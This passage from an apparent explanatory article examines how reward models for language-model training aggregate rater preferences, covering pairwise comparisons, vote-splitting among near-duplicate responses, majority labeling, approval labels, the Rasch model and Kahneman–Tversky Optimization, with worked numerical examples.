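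The winner depends on how often C appears in the comparisons. Suppose trainers collect 1,000 comparisons of A with B. If they also collect 500 of A with C and 500 of B with C, A and B tie. A wins if fewer comparisons include C, and B wins if more do. If trainers compare A with B and A with C but never B with C, the model fits the data perfectly and gives B and C equal scores, although all five raters prefer B to C.

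*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives some idea of how common such changes are. It treats the possible answers to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys as candidates, estimates how much different groups of respondents favoured each one, and calculates the Borda order for different mixes of answers. Changing the mix could alter the order for 20% of the questions and the top answer for 9%. In half of the affected cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough.

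Most of these orders would stay the same under any mix, but a fifth could change, which is a lot if trainers choose the mix without thinking about it. The figures are rough because they depend on a model of how each group would compare answers. In a constructed example from the same paper, adding a third response reverses the order of two others. This example is less persuasive because those two were almost tied, at 50.2% to 49.8%.

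### Choosing the best of several responses

Some trainers show raters more than two responses and ask for the best. The usual model then assumes that the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on what else is on the list. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as the theory of individual choice does. Arrow's condition of the same name concerns a group's ranking rather than the probabilities of choices.

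The assumption fails when responses are near-duplicates. Suppose 60% of raters want one kind of response, 40% want another, and nobody cares which response of their preferred kind they get. If a list has two responses of the popular kind and one of the other, the choices split 30%, 30% and 40%. A model fitted to these choices gives the unpopular response the highest score, by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. With one response of each kind, the popular one would have won 60% to 40%.

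This creates a perverse incentive because the language model being trained usually supplies the responses. The more it already writes what most people want, the more those responses split the vote, and the more training pushes it towards the less popular kind. In a simplified setting, Xu and colleagues prove that with enough data the model ends up writing only the unpopular kind if, among lists that contain both kinds, the popular kind makes up a larger share of the responses than of the raters' choices.

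Suppose 80% of the sampled responses are of the popular kind. In lists of four that contain both kinds, the popular kind makes up 66% of the responses on average. Only 60% of raters choose it, which is less than its share of the responses, so training fails to put it ahead. This failure needs lists of at least three responses, because in a mixed list of two the popular kind always makes up half, and a majority of raters is enough to put it ahead.

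Xu and colleagues also produced the failure in a real reward model. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5's answers were typically shorter and GPT-4's more informative. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, who were instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. They picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, whether they saw two answers or four.

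A reward model trained on 800 pairs predicted about 70% of choices in a test. Another, trained on 800 lists with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, got fewer than half right, worse than guessing. The main experiment used one question and no human raters, but simple arithmetic predicts the result. If three GPT-4 answers share 70% of the choices, each gets about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

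Xu and colleagues suggest that trainers could convert each choice into several pairwise comparisons, though they warn that this may have its own flaws. The obvious method is to count the chosen response as beating every other response on the list. This fails in the 60–40 example because the unpopular response still beats each popular one by 40 to 30.

Approval labels would avoid the problem here. Each response of the popular kind would get 60% approval and the other 40%, however many copies the list contained. But every rater in the example has dichotomous preferences, which is the best possible case for approval labels.

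Near-duplicates can skew what a model writes even when raters see only pairs. Inclusive learning aims to make a model write each kind of response as often as people prefer it. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, the popular kind can be written in 10 ways. If the unpopular kind can also be written in 10 ways, the trained model writes the popular kind 60% of the time, as intended. If the unpopular kind can be written in 100 ways, this drops to 13%. The researchers expect this effect to favour long answers, which people can usually phrase in more ways than short ones.

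### Settling each pair by majority first

Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote when several raters compare the same pair, and training only on the winner. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model then ranks responses by how many others each one beats by majority, which is the Copeland rule. In the five-rater example, A beats both B and C, so A comes first with or without C. Any response that beats every other by majority stays first no matter which of the others the trainers leave out.

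Other responses have no such protection. Consider the three raters from the first section who rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, and add a near-copy of C that each of them ranks just below C. B beats both C and the copy, while A beats only B, so the trained model ranks B above A. If the trainers remove C and its copy, A comes first because two of the three raters prefer it to B.

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary training often follows the Copeland rule because companies have only one person label each pair to save money. They offer this to explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well despite breaking many of the conditions that voting theorists favour.

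The explanation seems weak when raters disagree. The model's order agrees with the majority of the labels on each pair, but if a pair has only one label, that majority is one person. If we separately draw one of our five raters at random to label each pair, A finishes ahead of B in 36% of cases, B finishes ahead of A in 40%, and they tie in the rest. B finishes ahead more often, as it did under the Borda count, even though most of the raters prefer A.

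### Fitting approvals directly

A simple model of approval labels gives each response its own score and makes the chance of approval a logistic function of that score. If a share s of raters approve a response, its best-fitting score is ln(s/(1 − s)). A's 60% approval gives it a score of 0.41, which does not depend on B or C. With an absolute cut-off of 5, all five raters approve B and none approve C. The best-fitting scores would then be positive infinity for B and negative infinity for C, so trainers would add a penalty on large scores. B would still score higher than A, with or without C in the data.

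When raters use relative cut-offs, the model's scores reproduce their inconsistency. If the five raters approve whatever they value above their average for the list, B's approval share is 100% with C on the list and 40% without it, while A's is 60% both times. A model trained on the first set of labels ranks B first, and one trained on the second ranks A first. When trainers pool the two sets, B ranks first only if more than a third of the labels come from lists that included C.

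Even with fixed labels, adding a response can change the order of the others, because real reward models calculate scores from features that responses share rather than learning a separate score for each response. This lets them score responses that nobody has labelled. Suppose the only feature is length, and A, B and C have 100, 200 and 300 words. If 60% of labellers approve of A and 100% approve of B, a model trained on those two gives longer responses higher scores, so it ranks B above A. Adding C, which has no approvals, to the training data reverses the trend, and the model ranks A above B.

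No rater changed a label here. C's labels can't affect the other approval counts, because each count is the sum of its own column, but they can affect a model that generalizes from them. A model with thousands of features can fit the labels much more closely than one with a single feature, so the effect should matter most for responses with few or no labels, which are the ones trainers need a reward model for.

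### How the rater's cut-off cancels

The statistician Georg Rasch's model for school tests separates a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. We can use it to separate a response's quality from a rater's strictness. The probability that a rater with cut-off c approves a response of quality q is 1/(1 + e^(c − q)). This is 50% when the quality equals the cut-off and rises towards 100% as quality increases.

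Suppose A and B have qualities a and b, and the rater's two labels are independent once we know her cut-off. We can then work out which one she approves when she approves exactly one:

1. The chance that she approves only A is e^(a − c)/D, where D is (1 + e^(a − c))(1 + e^(b − c)).
2. The chance that she approves only B is e^(b − c)/D.
3. If she approves exactly one, the chance that it is A is therefore e^(a − c)/(e^(a − c) + e^(b − c)).
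4. Every term contains e^(−c), which cancels and leaves 1/(1 + e^(b − a)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. The table gives an example in which A's quality is 1 and B's is 0.

| Rater's cut-off | Approves A | Approves B | Approves only A | Approves only B | Share for A when she approves exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (lenient) | 95% | 88% | 11.4% | 4.2% | 73% |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 73% |
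| 2 (strict) | 27% | 12% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 73% |

The lenient and strict raters approve very different numbers of responses, but the last column is the same for all three. Trainers can therefore collect approval labels, keep the pairs in which a rater approved one response and rejected the other, and fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to them.

A rater who approves everything or rejects everything adds nothing to this comparison, because she never approves just one of a pair. Approving both A and B might mean that both are good or that the rater is lenient, and the model can't distinguish these cases. Ties are so common that many labels go unused.

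The method removes differences in strictness between raters. This would help when lenient raters mostly see one response and strict raters mostly see the other, if enough of them judge both. The method also removes shifts in a rater's cut-off between batches, even if C's presence caused them, as long as the same cut-off applies to both A and B. It can't remove a shift between the two labels, such as when an interviewer becomes stricter just after meeting a strong candidate.

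If every rater labels both responses, the correction never changes which one leads, because raters who give both the same label don't affect the gap between the two approval counts. So the five raters with average cut-offs still reverse the order of A and B when C is removed. With C on the list, the three who prefer A approve both A and B, so their labels don't count, and B wins by 2 to 0. Without C, A wins by 3 to 2. The Rasch model assumes that raters agree about quality and differ only in strictness and chance errors, but these raters have different tastes.

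When different raters judge A and B, the correction can make the comparison between them depend on C, for example when one group labels A and C and another labels B and C.

| | First group approves | Second group approves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | – |
| B | – | 50% |
| C | 80% | 20% |

Without C, we can compare only the approval rates, 60% for A and 50% for B, so A leads. With C, the Rasch model attributes the first group's approval of C to leniency and lowers A's score to correct for it. If each rater's labels are independent, the model puts B ahead of A and predicts that a rater who approves only one of them will approve B 91% of the time.

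That conclusion is right if the first group is more lenient. But if both groups are equally strict and the first likes C more, the original order was right and adding C made it wrong. The labels in the table are consistent with both explanations. Having some raters judge both A and B would be a direct check.

### Raters with different tastes

Pairwise comparisons have a related problem when they are anonymous, meaning that nobody knows which rater made which choice. Suppose trainers want to rank responses by the average value raters place on them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no method can reliably learn this ranking from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many are collected.

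In an example from the paper, every rater values A at 0.5. Nine-tenths of them value B at 1, but the other tenth find it offensive and value it at −10. If each rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, B wins 56% of comparisons, although its average value is −0.1, below A's. B also wins 56% of comparisons in a second population, where everyone values it 0.24 above A. The two populations produce the same data, but by average value A should rank first in the first population and B in the second.

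Approval labels don't solve this. If each rater in the first population approves according to the Rasch formula with a cut-off of 0, A gets 62% approval and B gets 66%. A rater who hates B can do no more than disapprove of it, just as she can do no more than choose A in a comparison.

Knowing the raters' types helps in estimating the population's average preference. Suppose the population consists of several equally common types, and one rater of each type compares A with B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that they all choose A rather than all choose B are the product of their individual odds. That product depends only on the sum of the differences in value that each rater sees between A and B, so the average difference can be estimated from the cases where the raters all agree. Similarly, in the Rasch model, the difference in quality between two responses can be estimated from the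 cases where a rater approves exactly one of them.

However, trainers must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The paper proves that with more than three types, any method in a broad class that learns the right order directly must do this. In an example with two types, the first values A at 6 and B at 1, and the second values A at 3 and B at 9. They would agree on fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons.

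The researchers tested the method on a Llama 3 reward model, using three types of simulated raters who preferred long, short and medium-length conversations. The model ordered 93.9% of test pairs as the average value would, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. But the simulation kept drawing new opinions on each pair until all three types agreed, and the gain does not account for the labels discarded in the process.

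Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous choices reveal little about why raters disagree. If raters split 50–50 between A and B, each rater may be wavering, half may firmly prefer A and half B, or nobody may have a preference but everyone had to pick one. Asking the same people again can identify firm disagreement, since firm raters repeat their answers and the others often don't. Letting raters abstain identifies those with no preference, and both methods are needed to tell all three cases apart.

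A rater can do something like abstain by giving both responses the same approval label. But matching labels don't always mean the rater has no preference, since the three raters who prefer A also approve both responses when their cut-off is 5.

### Adding two fixed standards

Pairwise comparisons also don't show whether a response is good. Liu and colleagues note that adding the same amount to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so the data can identify only differences between scores. A reward model might give the better of two terrible answers a score of 3 and the better of two excellent answers a score of 1.

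*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives each response an average value and a spread, which reflects how much raters disagree about it. Comparisons alone can't determine the level or scale of these numbers, since doubling every average and every spread doesn't change the predicted choices. The paper therefore supplements the comparisons with two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether it meets a low standard and whether it meets a high one.

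If values follow a bell curve, we can work out both numbers from the share of raters who say yes at each standard. Suppose the low standard is 0 and the high standard is 1.

| | Above 0 | Above 1 | Average value | Spread (standard deviation) | Predicted share above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response P | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| Response Q | 69% | 50% | 1 | 2 | 31% |

With a single approval label and a cut-off of 1, the responses would tie. Adding the second label shows that Q is more divisive and lets us predict how their order depends on strictness, with P ahead at a cut-off of 0 and Q ahead at a cut-off of 2. This is useful if raters may move their cut-offs. But the bell curve is a strong assumption, and it would fit our five raters badly, since three of them value A at 10 and two value it at 2.

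Fang and colleagues report that the extra labels improved reward models on four data sets in which people or models often disagreed. Few data sets contain such labels, so the researchers produced them from the scores of another reward model or of a language model acting as a judge. They set the two standards at fixed percentiles of the scores in the training data, so the standards were not absolute, and the labels could change with the set of responses. If trainers added many weak responses, both standards would fall, and some responses that had failed would pass. Standards written down in advance would avoid this, if raters could stick to them.

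### Training on single labels

All the pairwise methods need at least two responses to a prompt, which is awkward for a company whose users see one response and click thumbs up or thumbs down. In 2024 Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a language model directly on these labels. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

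For each response, KTO calculates r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the response has become since training began. The reference point, z, is the average of r over the responses that the model now writes, which measures how far the whole model has moved from its starting point. In practice, trainers estimate z roughly by matching prompts with responses to other prompts. The loss, which training tries to make small, depends on the label:

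- If the rater approved, the loss is w₁ × (1 − σ(β(r − z))).
- If she disapproved, it is w₀ × (1 − σ(β(z − r))).

Here σ is the logistic function, β controls how sharply the loss changes, and w₁ and w₀ are weights that trainers choose. An approval pushes r above the reference point and a disapproval pushes it below.

The first formula contains the Rasch model's probability of approval, with βr as the quality and βz as the cut-off. This cut-off is a property of the language model and is the same for every rater, so KTO doesn't correct for how strict or lenient raters are. If lenient users mostly ask about cooking and strict users mostly ask about law, law answers will get more disapprovals than cooking answers of the same quality.

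KTO also treats disagreement differently from a model of approval shares. Suppose a share s of raters approve a response and the reference point is fixed. The average loss is then minimized by making σ(β(r − z)) as high as possible if w₁s > w₀(1 − s), and as low as possible if w₁s < w₀(1 − s). With equal weights, training keeps raising r for any response that more than half of raters approve and keeps lowering it for any that fewer than half approve. In the five-rater example with a cut-off of 5, it raises r for both A, with 60% approval, and B, with 100%. The push on B is five times as strong at first, but the optimal value of σ(β(r − z)) is the same for both.

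In effect, KTO applies a quota set by the weights. Trainers often have many more labels of one kind than the other, and a natural remedy is to weight the labels so that approvals and disapprovals have equal total influence. The quota then equals the approval rate of the whole data set, so it depends on which other responses are included, even if every rater's cut-off is absolute.

| Training data | Approval rate of the whole set | A (60%) | B (100%) |
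|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 53% | Pushed up | Pushed up |
| A and B | 80% | Pushed down | Pushed up |

Removing C means that A is discouraged rather than encouraged, even though A's labels are the same. B stays ahead of A in both cases because the push always increases with the approval share. Equal weights would avoid the change in A, but the model would then learn mostly what to avoid if the data set had very few approvals.

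Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization, which needs pairs of responses, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, and that it could match that method with up to 90% fewer approved examples. These results measure the overall quality of a model's writing, which can improve even as the ranking of particular responses changes. They may also depend on whether people judge the writing by choosing between responses or by rating them, as they did in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

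When each prompt has only one response, an approval label also can't show whether the rater approved the response because it was good or because the question was easy. If the same rater labeled two or more responses to each prompt, trainers could remove the effects of both the prompt's difficulty and the rater's strictness, but they would lose the pairs in which both responses get the same label.
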